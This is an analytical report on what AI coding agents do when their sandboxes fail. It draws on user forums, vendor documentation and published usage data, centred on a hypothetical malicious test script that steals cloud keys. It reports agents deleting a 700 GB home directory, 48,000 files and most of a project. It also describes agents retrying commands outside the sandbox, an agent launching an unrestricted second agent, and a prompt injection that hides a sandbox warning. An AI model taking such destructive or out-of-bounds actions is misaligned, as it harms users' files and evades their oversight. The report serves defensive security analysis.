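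Staff said there was no good workaround that kept the sandbox on, but that version 3.13 would at least show a clearer error. Someone who later asked about progress was told that turning sandboxing off "is what unblocks agent commands". If a team administrator had locked the setting, the administrator would have to change it.

That advice was honest, but it left out the choice that matters most once the sandbox is off:

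| Run mode with sandboxing off | What happens to `make test` |
| :- | :- |
| Allowlist, with nothing on the list | The user decides |
| Auto-review | The classifier decides |
| Run Everything | It runs |

The first row is Cursor's documented fallback, set up by hand. Staff could have added a sentence recommending it. The last person to post in the thread had instead chosen "Run Everything (Unsandboxed)", which removed both the sandbox and the prompts, and reported that they still couldn't run commands.

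Staff had blurred the same distinction months earlier. The sandbox crashed for an Arch Linux user in version 2.5.17, when Linux support was still unfinished, and staff replied in *Bug* that the user should choose "Ask Every Time or Run Everything". Either setting would get the user working again, but only "Ask Every Time" requires the user to approve each command.

By late August 2026, staff had announced no fix for the Red Hat fault. The list of changes in the November documentation doesn't include one either, though it covers the run modes and may leave out bug fixes.

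### Antigravity on Ubuntu 24.04

Antigravity has three security modes: Full access, Sandboxed and Strict. A separate setting controls whether commands wait for approval, so choosing Full access removes the sandbox but not necessarily the approval prompts.

In *Linux sandbox*, users of version 2.1.1 report that every command fails in Sandboxed mode, even `echo foo`, which only prints a word. One of them, on Ubuntu 24.04, found the cause in a log. The system had denied Antigravity's sandbox program permission to remount `/proc/cpuinfo`, a file that describes the processor.

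This user had already checked for common causes and found that user namespaces were available, Ubuntu's restriction was off, and the permissions on Chrome's sandbox helper were correct. The user also reported performing the same operation by hand and concluded that the fault was in Antigravity. That is plausible, but the command in the post only mounts the file, and the step that failed was remounting it. Something on the machine could still have been blocking the remount.

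When its commands kept failing, the agent asked the user to run them instead. The user runs them in an ordinary terminal, where `make test` has the same access it would have had without a sandbox, so this fallback is less cautious than it looks. It is also slow. In *Error executing cascade step*, a Windows user with a related fault describes pasting the agent's commands into PowerShell and reporting the results back, which meant staying at the computer instead of doing other work.

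The Ubuntu user understandably asked Google for a supported way to disable the sandbox, and also asked whether going back to an older version would be safe.

Another user in the thread switched from Sandboxed to Full access without waiting for an answer, and commands worked immediately. The user called the change "a workaround, not a fix", advised anyone with credentials on their machine to consider the risk first, and hoped Sandboxed mode would one day work on Linux. This person understood the danger and accepted it, much as Herley would predict.

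Full access doesn't always fix the problem, though. Users had reported the same connection error since version 2.0, and one writes that Full access made no difference (*Since antigravity IDE 2.0, Agent can't use terminal "connection reset by peer*). Another asked the agent, which suggested either disabling the sandbox or changing a kernel setting. The user then asked the forum whether the kernel command was safe.

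By late October 2026, nobody from Google had replied in the Ubuntu thread or announced a fix there.

### Antigravity on Windows

The Windows user who was pasting commands into PowerShell had a simpler problem. From version 1.21.6, Antigravity tried to sandbox commands on Windows, where it had no sandbox, and every command failed. Strict mode turned the sandbox on automatically, so some users could run commands again after turning Strict mode off, but this didn't work for others. One person instead made a narrower exception by adding the blocked command to a list in the settings. Google's staff passed the problem to their engineers.

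Antigravity later offered Sandboxed mode on Windows too. In *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode*, a user reports that in version 2.1.1 the agent hung on even a simple `echo`, while Full access worked. The user wanted the sandbox and didn't accept Full access as a fix. Someone who replied on Google's forum ran similar commands without trouble, so the fault evidently doesn't affect every machine.

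The same user reported that a fresh installation starts in Full access. If so, most people would never encounter a broken sandbox, and the fault would mainly affect those who had chosen more protection. It would also make the report from the Cursor user with the virtual machine less informative, because that user wrote that Antigravity worked perfectly there but may have been running it without a sandbox.

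Some advice on Google's forum went further than the Cursor staff's. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a user complained about constant prompts and said the agent was already in a sandboxed environment. The person who replied recommended Full access, automatic approval of commands, and a wildcard that lets any command run outside the sandbox, without asking what the user meant by a sandboxed environment or mentioning any risk. Those settings may be reasonable inside a disposable virtual machine, but other people with the same complaint can find the reply and follow it on their own laptops.

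### Who kept a sandbox

The forum threads are useful evidence of how particular failures happened, because users posted logs and repeatable tests. They also record what staff advised. They can't show how common these problems are, because people post when something breaks, and a developer whose Cursor fell back smoothly to approval prompts would have had no reason to write. Several reports may also describe the same fault.

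A few of them show what users did next:

| User | What they did | Sandbox at last report |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Cursor, Ubuntu | Repaired the AppArmor profile | On |
| Cursor, Debian 13 | Repaired the profile after each update | On |
| Cursor, Kubuntu 24.04 | Went back to version 2.3.34 | Apparently on |
| Cursor, shared cluster | Ran Cursor without the sandbox, or used Codex | Off in Cursor |
| Cursor, Rocky Linux 9 | Turned sandboxing off | Off |
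| Antigravity, Ubuntu 24.04 | Switched to Full access | Off |

The first three users could keep the sandbox and did so even when it was inconvenient. The Kubuntu user, in *Linux update no longer runs in sandboxed mode*, gave up newer features, and presumably any security fixes in the newer versions, to keep it. The last three users had no practical way to repair the sandbox, and none has reported turning it back on, though they may have done so without posting.

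Six self-selected users are weak evidence about users in general, but they suggest that the share of people who switch a sandbox off depends partly on whether the tool's maker gives them a fix they can apply themselves. The exposure model treats that share as a fixed number.

The user on the shared cluster had the least choice, because Cursor's sandbox failed there due to the incomplete profile, and the only people who could change the profile, the cluster's administrators, were reluctant to. The sandbox started when the user ran it under `strace`, a debugging tool, because Ubuntu's kernel applies the restriction less strictly to programs under a debugger. Staff confirmed that this was the only workaround without administrator rights. After a few weeks the user was running Cursor without its sandbox or switching to Codex, whose sandbox worked better on the cluster. Staff called this "a real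 signal of impact" and passed it on to the engineers, but had no date for a fix.

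## Zed, VS Code, Gemini CLI, GitLab Duo and OpenShell: other answers to a missing sandbox

Cursor and Antigravity often failed in ways their makers hadn't planned. Several other companies decided in advance what their tools should do when a sandbox prerequisite is missing. Zed may run the command and add a warning, GitHub's Copilot app refuses to run it, and GitLab's editor extension offers a button that turns the sandbox off.

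### Zed's two rules about bubblewrap

Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent. According to a Zed blog post, the agent's sandbox has been on by default for all users since version 1.14. It covers the agent's terminal commands and a tool that fetches web pages. Zed's *Sandboxing* lists the prerequisites: bubblewrap on Linux, WSL on Windows and nothing extra on a Mac.

In a working sandbox, the malicious `make test` can read the cloud keys, but it has no network access unless the user grants it, so the keys stay on the machine. If bubblewrap is missing or can't create a sandbox, Zed may run the command unsandboxed and add a warning to the tool output, and the script can then send the keys. Because the sandbox is on by default, this can happen to someone who has never heard of bubblewrap. Zed's separate tool permissions still apply, so a user who has set Zed to confirm every terminal command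 should at least get a prompt.

Zed is much stricter about copies of bubblewrap that are setuid root, meaning that they run with root's powers whoever starts them. Some distributions used to install bubblewrap this way, but Zed refuses to use such a copy. Some of the arguments that Zed passes to bubblewrap depend on what the model has asked for, such as a folder it wants to write to. If a bug let one of those arguments do harm in a setuid copy, an attacker could take over the whole machine. Zed's sandbox relies entirely on unprivileged user namespaces, so a setuid copy would add this risk without any benefit.

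If the only copy of `bwrap` on the machine is setuid, Zed refuses to run it and has no bubblewrap it can use. Zed's rule for that situation allows the command to run unsandboxed. The documentation doesn't connect the two rules, but together they suggest that `make test` could run with no sandbox on a machine where the setuid `bwrap` would probably have confined it.

This follows a consistent principle that a sandbox should never leave the machine less secure than having none. But it is a bad tradeoff for a developer with cloud keys, because an attacker needs a bug in bubblewrap to exploit the setuid copy but needs no bug to steal the keys through an unsandboxed command. Zed could instead reject the setuid copy and ask the user before running anything without a sandbox.

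Zed does refuse to run a command in at least one case, when it detects what its developers call a symlink swap. Suppose the user approves the agent's request for write access to `/foo/bar`. Just before bubblewrap starts, another process replaces that folder with a symbolic link to the user's home directory. Bubblewrap would then make the home directory writable, and the attacker could add their own login key. The attacker usually has only a few hundred microseconds to make the swap, but can keep trying.

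Zed's developers recommend asking of any such failure, "Could an attacker make this happen?" By that test, which also applies to Chrome's revocation checks, Zed's fallback is easier to justify when bubblewrap was never installed than when it is installed but fails to create the sandbox.

On Windows without WSL, Zed runs the command in the ordinary Windows shell, with no sandbox. A command written for Linux paths may then behave differently, which could confuse the user. With WSL, the sandbox works, but it is weaker for projects stored on the Windows drive, because Zed can't fully guarantee its protection against swapped paths there. Zed warns about this weakness and keeps the sandbox on, and its developers tried to exploit the weakness but couldn't.

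Zed's `allow_unsandboxed` setting permanently turns off the sandbox, and users may be able to enable it without opening the settings file. When the agent asks to run a command outside the sandbox, the user can agree for one action, for the rest of the conversation, or always. Zed saves "always" answers among its sandbox permissions, and the only listed permission that fits this request is `allow_unsandboxed`, which covers every command. A user who clicks "always" to run one command may therefore turn off the whole sandbox, though Zed doesn't say this explicitly.

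### Who reads the tool output

Tool output is the text that a command returns to the agent, and the model reads it to decide what to do next. The user can usually open it in the chat, but has little reason to when the agent reports that the tests passed. The agent might pass the warning on or offer to install bubblewrap, but it might equally leave the warning out of its summary, since the user asked about the tests.

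The warning also shares this space with text from an untrusted program. A test suite can print several hundred lines, and a malicious one can print more to bury the warning. It could also print a prompt injection, such as a sentence meant to convince the agent that the missing sandbox is expected. A warning that arrives with the results is also too late to stop the script from taking the keys.

Users who read every result will see Zed's warning that it ran a command without the sandbox, but for everyone else the fallback may be close to running silently. The padlock icon at the top of the conversation, which already shows the sandbox's state when the user points at it, would be a better place for the message. If the padlock visibly opened as soon as Zed found that bubblewrap was missing, the user could learn of the fault before the first command ran.

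GitHub has tried something similar in Copilot CLI, its terminal agent. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, the status line shows "sandbox enabled" while the sandbox is in use. A user might not notice when those words are missing, but the command `/sandbox status` reports whether the sandbox is on, based on what the session actually enforces.

### The "Disable Sandboxing" button

GitLab Duo is the coding assistant of GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. Code that GitLab published for its Visual Studio Code extension adds a sandbox setting, which is off by default. If a user has turned it on but can't use it, the editor shows them a warning that names the missing programs, such as `bwrap`, and can include a command for installing each one.

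The extension shows the warning once for a set of missing programs and again if the set changes. On an unsupported platform, it reports only that the platform is unsupported, so the user doesn't install packages that wouldn't help. The code doesn't show whether Duo then runs commands unprotected or refuses them.

The warning in GitLab's extension has two buttons, "Open Settings" and "Disable Sandboxing". Installing the missing package means opening a terminal and perhaps finding an administrator, while disabling the sandbox takes one click. The extension then stops warning the user, so nothing prompts them to turn the sandbox back on once the package is installed. Chrome's "No usable sandbox!" error also includes the flag that removes the protection, but users have to type it themselves.

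Clicking the button to turn the sandbox off can do harm even if the tool is already running commands unprotected, because the sandbox can stay off after the missing package is installed. The user's only benefit is that the message stops. Suppose, using the exposure model's invented figures, that 100 machines lack the package for 10 days. If nobody changes the setting, the total is 1,000 machine-days of exposure. If 20 users turn the sandbox off for 100 days, they add 2,000 machine-days and the other 80 users add 800, for a total of 2,800.

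The button has some merit. A user on an unsupported platform has nothing to install, and a user who can't find the off switch may follow worse advice from a forum. Disabling the sandbox in GitLab's settings at least doesn't affect the machine's other protections. But a button that silenced the warning until the fault was fixed would meet the same need, as would one that copied the installation command.

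GitHub's Copilot app, a separate desktop program, has a different button, "Retry sandbox". When the sandbox can't start, the app displays "Sandbox unavailable", and the user is supposed to fix the reported problem and click the button, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*. The user can still turn the sandbox off with the command `/sandbox off`, but the easiest option to click is the one that tries to start it again.

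### Refusal in Copilot and VS Code

The Copilot app's sandbox is off by default. On Linux it needs bubblewrap and `slirp4netns`, a program that provides a private network connection. The app doesn't check for these when a user turns the sandbox on, only when the agent first starts a sandboxed shell. If the machine can't enforce the policy, the shell fails and "does not run unsandboxed", so `make test` doesn't run and the keys are safe.

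If the check comes late, a developer may turn the sandbox on, see the setting saved and learn only during the next task that the sandbox doesn't work. GitHub warns that the app's policy summary "does not confirm that the sandbox is running". Because the app won't run commands without the sandbox, the developer loses some time but the keys aren't exposed. The same late check would be dangerous in a tool that ran commands anyway.

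GitHub also limits how long some overrides last. In Copilot CLI, `/sandbox disable` normally changes the saved setting, so it affects future sessions too, while the `--no-sandbox` flag affects only one session. If an organization requires the sandbox but permits exceptions, `/sandbox disable` also applies only to the current session. In the exposure model, a forgotten override then lasts perhaps a day instead of months. An organization can also forbid exceptions.

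Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's editor, has settings for its agent's sandbox, which is off by default according to Microsoft's *AI settings reference*. Users can also turn the sandbox on or off for one session from the menu where they choose how much the agent may do without asking. In February, GitHub (2026) listed the sandbox as experimental and available only on Macs and Linux. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* now describes it as a preview on those systems and WSL2, and as experimental on Windows.

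VS Code blocks terminal commands when an organization requires the sandbox and forbids exceptions, but the machine can't run it. According to the release notes reproduced in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.145, released on November 4, 2026, improved the banner that explains the block. It now names the specific cause, such as a missing dependency, and links to instructions for fixing it. The notes also suggest running the agent's tools in the cloud, where the account allows it. This lets a blocked developer keep working without running unprotected commands on their own laptop, an option few other tools offer. The notes don't cover what happens when the sandbox can't run for someone who turned it on by choice.

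If VS Code can't obtain an organization's default permission level, new sessions ask for approval of anything the user hasn't already allowed. Before version 1.145, however, if an organization allowed only MCP servers from its own registry, a failed attempt to refresh that policy removed the restriction until the next successful attempt. VS Code now keeps the last policy it received, much as Chrome keeps its list of revoked certificates. An agent that downloads its sandbox requirement from a server would also need to keep the last version it received, or a network fault could turn the requirement off.

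### What a retry gives up

Microsoft and GitHub also weaken a working sandbox in stages when it blocks a command, instead of removing it all at once. GitHub (2026) announced in June that VS Code commands that need the network "are automatically retried with broader network permissions", while the file restrictions stay in place. This protects the keys from `make test` only if the file restrictions stop it from reading the credentials file.

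Copilot CLI can do the reverse on Windows. If the user approves a retry, it may first relax the file and process restrictions but keep the network restrictions, a state it labels "sandbox relaxed". Outbound connections are allowed by default, so a malicious script could already read the keys and send them out at this stage.

Even if the user has blocked the network, Copilot CLI can run the command fully outside the sandbox under the same approval when the relaxed attempt also fails. A script that tries to use the network could therefore fail twice and, on the third attempt, get network access and everything else the sandbox blocked. The prompt describes the full bypass, but the user has to understand that one click may approve both steps. Separate approvals would require an extra click only when the first retry failed.

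### Refusal by Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Google's Gemini CLI, a terminal agent, left its sandbox off by default in its open-source code from 2025. If the user turned it on, the program looked for Seatbelt on a Mac and otherwise for Docker or Podman, a similar container program. If it found none, it exited with an error that advised installing Docker or Podman, much as Claude Code refuses to run with `failIfUnavailable`. Starting Gemini CLI again without the sandbox option is quicker than installing Docker. Later versions may behave differently.

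OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people often run continuously and message through chat apps. Its sandbox is off by default and normally uses Docker. Each sandbox starts from an image, a prepared set of files and programs. If the default image is missing, OpenClaw's documentation says, sandboxed runs "fail fast with a build instruction". OpenClaw doesn't silently use a plain Debian image instead.

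The reason is that the default image includes Python, which OpenClaw's file-editing tools need, and the plain image doesn't. The plain image would have isolated commands just as well, so the refusal prevents a confusing malfunction more than a security failure. The refusal also comes at a good time, because a user without the default image has probably only just turned the sandbox on, and the error includes the fix. The documentation doesn't describe what happens if Docker itself is missing.

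OpenClaw also gives better advice about a related fault on Ubuntu than some users of other tools received. When Codex runs inside an OpenClaw container and can't create a namespace, the documentation recommends an AppArmor profile first, and the system-wide setting only as a fallback because it weakens security.

### OpenShell and the choice between two modes

NVIDIA's OpenShell is a sandbox for running various coding agents. In addition to a container, it uses Landlock for files and seccomp for system calls. Whoever writes an OpenShell policy chooses how Landlock behaves on an older kernel. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best coding agent sandbox that supports kernel-level process isolation?* (2026), `best_effort` uses the newest version of Landlock that the kernel supports, and `hard_requirement` fails if the version the policy needs is unavailable.

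For example, a server running Linux 5.15 has only the first version of Landlock, but its sandbox policy needs a later version that can stop programs from truncating files. The policy hides a folder of keys and makes a folder of test data read-only. With `best_effort`, the sandbox starts, and `make test` can't read the keys or write new contents to the test data, but Landlock won't stop it from emptying those files. With `hard_requirement`, the sandbox doesn't start and the tests don't run.

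For someone who cares only about protecting the keys, `best_effort` is the better choice on this server, because the missing feature doesn't affect reading. On a server whose kernel is too old for Landlock, `best_effort` would presumably apply no Landlock rules at all. Seccomp would still apply, and the agent would still run in its container as an unprivileged user without `sudo`. But if someone had mounted the key folder into the container, the script might be able to read it. A policy author who chose `best_effort` after testing on the first server may not expect this. A third mode that refuses to start the sandbox below a minimum Landlock version would suit both servers.

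OpenShell at least lets the policy author, who may know what the sandbox is protecting, decide what happens when it cannot start. Salaün's kernel guide recommends best effort to programmers in general, but an OpenShell policy author can use `hard_requirement` for strangers' code and `best_effort` for their own.

### When a working sandbox would not have helped

Cortex Code, a terminal agent from the data company Snowflake, has an experimental sandbox that is off by default. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, when a command can't run in the sandbox, the agent may ask the user to approve running it outside. If an administrator or user has set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, the command fails instead. The page covers this rule for incompatible commands, such as those that need a forbidden domain, but not for a missing bubblewrap package.

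Cortex Code's sandbox lets commands read any file and contact any domain unless the user adds restrictions, so `make test` can steal the cloud keys even while the sandbox is working. The default sandbox mainly protects against unwanted changes to files. Refusing to run without it would block as much of the user's work as it would in Zed but prevent much less theft.

Cortex Code also gives a project's settings priority over the user's, so a stranger's repository could turn off a sandbox the user had turned on, or exempt `make` from it, unless an administrator enforces the policy. GitHub's Copilot CLI prevents this by not accepting sandbox settings from a repository.

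### The tools compared

| Tool | On by default | Main needs on Linux | When they are missing | Who gets the message | How to turn it off |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Zed | Yes | Non-setuid bubblewrap | May run the command with a warning | The model, and a user who reads the output | `allow_unsandboxed` |
| VS Code | No | A supported system and its packages | Blocks commands if the organization requires the sandbox without exceptions | The user, in a banner | Session menu or settings, unless managed |
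| Copilot app | No | Bubblewrap, `slirp4netns` | Refuses the command | The user, with a retry button | `/sandbox off` |
| GitLab Duo | No | Bubblewrap and possibly other programs | Warns; effect on commands undocumented | The user, in the editor | "Disable Sandboxing" button |
| Gemini CLI (2025) | No | Docker or Podman | Exits with an error | The user, in the terminal | Start without the sandbox option |
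| OpenShell | Yes, for agents run in it | Landlock, seccomp | Weaker file rules or refusal, as the policy specifies | Undocumented | Run the agent outside OpenShell |
| OpenClaw | No | Docker and a prepared image | Refuses if the default image is missing | Whoever sees the failed run | Set the sandbox mode to `off` |
| Cortex Code | No | Bubblewrap, `socat`, `ripgrep` | Undocumented | Undocumented | `/sandbox runtime off` |

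## Full-access modes: how many developers run agents without protection

Several of the Cursor and Antigravity users who couldn't repair a broken sandbox ran the agent without one. Developers whose tools work normally also give up protection, usually because they are tired of approval prompts. Anthropic, OpenAI and outside researchers published a good deal of data about this in 2026. Most of it measures how often agents run without prompts, though, and those agents may still be sandboxed.

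### What the switches turn off

Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag starts a session in `bypassPermissions` mode, where Claude acts without asking, except for a few actions that always need approval. The flag doesn't turn off the sandbox, so if the developer has a working one, `make test` still runs inside it. But in this mode, Claude can normally retry a blocked command outside the sandbox without approval.

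Codex's `danger-full-access` turns off the sandbox, and a separate approval policy determines whether Codex still asks for approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, point out that the environment then enforces no rules, which leaves the model's training as the only restraint.

| Switch | Approval prompts | Sandbox |
| :- | :- | :- |
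| Claude Code, `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | Almost all off | Unchanged |
| Codex, `danger-full-access` | Depends on the approval policy | Off |
| Cursor, "Run Everything (Unsandboxed)" | Off | Off |
| Antigravity, Full access | Depends on a separate setting | Off |

The warnings in the first two names are presumably meant to make people hesitate, and they also make the settings easy to spot in a colleague's script. Anthropic tells users to run its flag only inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, which confines all of Claude Code rather than just its shell commands. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start as root with the flag. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a stranger's repository can't turn the mode on either, because the session starts with ordinary prompts even if the project's settings file sets `bypassPermissions`.

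A frightening flag name deters only people who read it, and a developer who puts the flag in a shell alias types "dangerously" once and never has to look at it again. Users also have a friendlier name for such modes, "YOLO mode", from "you only live once". Trębacz and colleagues found a Codex configuration that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which let the agent start a second, unrestricted Codex.

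### Approving from habit

Some developers keep the prompts on and approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, but doesn't give the sample or the period. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. As with Vista's prompts, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users approve out of habit. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they evidently read some things before agreeing. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, which reveals little about how they would treat a dangerous command.

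An experiment in the August post is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

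The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they might be more careful at home. That explains the decline over a session less well, since the environment stayed the same. The result is a problem for any tool that asks a person what to do when its sandbox can't start. The testers missed commands chosen to look dangerous, so people may be even more likely to miss the danger in a command that looks harmless, such as `make test`.

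Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, followed by a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them, and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, Reddit and other social networks, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

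In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, though that choice leaves a lasting override in place.

### Turning the prompts off

Other figures cover developers who have turned off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed interactive Claude Code sessions from people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories and counted the commands each file allowed without a prompt. Anthropic's August post adds usage data, apparently all from June 2026.

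| Source and date | What it counted | Result |
| :- | :- | -: |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Sessions with full automatic approval, users with under 50 sessions | About 20% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The same, users with 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| UpGuard, January 2026 | Files allowing any `rm` (delete) command | 22.2% |
| UpGuard, January 2026 | Files allowing any Python command | 14.5% |
| UpGuard, January 2026 | Files allowing any command through `bash` | 2.6% |
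| Anthropic, June 2026 | Interactive sessions that start in `bypassPermissions` | 25% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Users who have ever used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |

The rise from 20% to 40% may overstate how much any one person changes. Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so a new user could have reached 750 sessions only by averaging about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many of them were still watching. Watching helps when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a script can send a key file in less than a second, too quickly for a user to interrupt.

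The 62% figure includes both developers who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command and developers who use `bypassPermissions` every day.

UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), claims more than its data support. The scan counted files, and one developer may have several. About one file in five allowed any `rm` command, and about as many allowed any download with `curl` or any `git push`. These permissions are risky, but none gives unrestricted access. A rule allowing `bash` does give it, and a rule allowing Python comes close, because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. Developers normally keep these files out of their repositories, so the people who published them may be less careful than most.

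Anthropic reports that about half of the active users of the terminal version had created a rule allowing some shell command. It says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python, but it isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. So either about half of all users or about a quarter had made prompts easy to avoid.

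Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that a "sizable minority" of the company's own Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox, but they don't say how many used full access.

Academic work on configuration files doesn't show how many developers run agents without protection. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from a sample of 10,008 public repositories. Fewer than 1% declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that define automated jobs on GitHub. Madatha calls the result indicative only, because the program that searched for limits was fragile and found just 31 genuine cases. Many of the agent files contain written instructions for the model, and a developer may keep the sandbox settings somewhere else.

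### The same flag with and without isolation

Docker Sandboxes, a free product from the container company Docker, runs an agent inside a small virtual machine. According to Docker's *Claude Code*, Sandboxes starts Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` by default.

Suppose a developer runs the malicious `make test` this way and gives the virtual machine only the project folder. The script looks for `~/.aws/credentials` and finds nothing, because the developer's home directory is outside the machine. On an ordinary laptop with the same flag and no sandbox, the script takes the keys. Anthropic's statistics would presumably count both sessions as starting in `bypassPermissions`.

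Some risks remain with the virtual machine. The agent's changes normally reach the project folder on the real computer, so a script could plant a Git hook there that runs at the developer's next commit. Docker's clone mode keeps the changes inside the virtual machine until the developer fetches them. Copying cloud keys into the virtual machine also gives the script access to them again.

So 25% is an upper limit on the share of interactive sessions that started in this mode with no isolation, and the real share could be much lower. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment, and three of the people interviewed said they paid less attention to prompts in one. If developers act as they say, many of the sessions without prompts ran in isolated environments.

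The 25% figure also omits some exposed sessions. It doesn't include developers who work in an ordinary mode with no sandbox and a rule that allows `make`, though they are just as vulnerable to this script. It also omits unattended jobs, because Anthropic counted only interactive sessions. Nobody seems to have published the share of sessions that have neither a sandbox nor effective permission prompts.

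Skipping prompts inside a sandbox is reasonable while the sandbox works. But with the default settings, if Claude Code's own sandbox can't start, a developer who always uses `bypassPermissions` has no sandbox and no prompts, and ends up in full-access mode without having chosen it. Docker avoids this by running the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the agent can't start if the machine doesn't.

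### What a sandbox would have saved

In August 2026, a developer named Guillemot lost 700 GB of files to Claude Code. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) describes how it happened in *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录*. Guillemot's agents kept leaving files in the temporary directory `/tmp`, so he asked Claude to write a script that would give each agent its own folder there and delete the folder afterwards. Claude started a safety review of the script, and a second model tested whether the script would refuse to delete `/tmp` or the home directory. The script passed, but when the second model cleaned up after the test, it used a variable that still held the home directory's path and deleted that directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late and lost a week's work.

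Claude Code's sandbox, with its default write limits, would have prevented most of this loss if he had been working in a single project folder. The cleanup command could have deleted that project and some temporary files, but the kernel would have blocked it from deleting anything else in the home directory. In `bypassPermissions` mode, though, Claude Code could still have retried the command outside the sandbox and deleted the rest.

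*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A sandbox would have done little to help, because agents need to write to the project and sandboxes normally allow it. A recent backup or Git commit would have been more useful.

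Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Among the reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project. A sandbox that confines writes to the project can prevent much of that harm, but not the theft of secrets. It also can't prevent damage inside the project, which accounts for most of the other reports in that group.

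Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, and a sandbox poorly suited to the work contributed to 41. Zhong and colleagues write that repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox push users to disable it entirely. These counts don't measure how often agents do harm, because people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong.

In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files on a Windows machine in just over 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder that leads to another folder, so a command that seems to delete one can empty the other. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, but a virtual machine with access only to the project would have limited the damage to files the virtual machine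 could reach.

### Letting the sandbox replace the prompts

The simplest way to reduce pressure on users is to stop asking them to approve commands that a sandbox already confines. Codex does this by default, and Claude Code's optional auto-allow setting cut prompts by 84% in internal use at Anthropic. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval, while the other 720 would have interrupted a user.

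As with auto-allow, the prompts return when the sandbox fails. If all 10,000 of those actions needed approval, the user would see almost 14 times as many prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also notes that automatic approval "only works when the sandbox is correctly configured".

Narrower permissions help with the commands that remain. OpenAI's staff can let Codex view GitHub pull requests outside the sandbox without allowing every GitHub command. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system called ConLeash, which limits each "Always Allow" to a boundary such as one folder. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with ordinary prompts. People who click "Always Allow" to get rid of a prompt will probably keep doing so, but narrower permissions reduce what each click exposes.

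### Replacing the person with a classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes auto mode as a "safer long-running alternative" to the company's flag. According to the engineering post, Claude Code allows actions that only read files, and edits inside the project, without further review. Most other actions go to the classifier, which starts with a quick, deliberately strict check. If that check flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully before deciding whether to block it. Auto mode also ignores rules that allow every Python command, since these would let an agent bypass the review.

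Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is a large improvement for people who were skipping all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every command carefully.

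Few people seem to review that carefully. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different work.

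With Codex's Auto-review, a separate agent reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven refused requests and stopped to ask the user about the other three. If the approval policy is `never`, Codex makes no requests to leave the sandbox, so there is "nothing to review", according to OpenAI's documentation.

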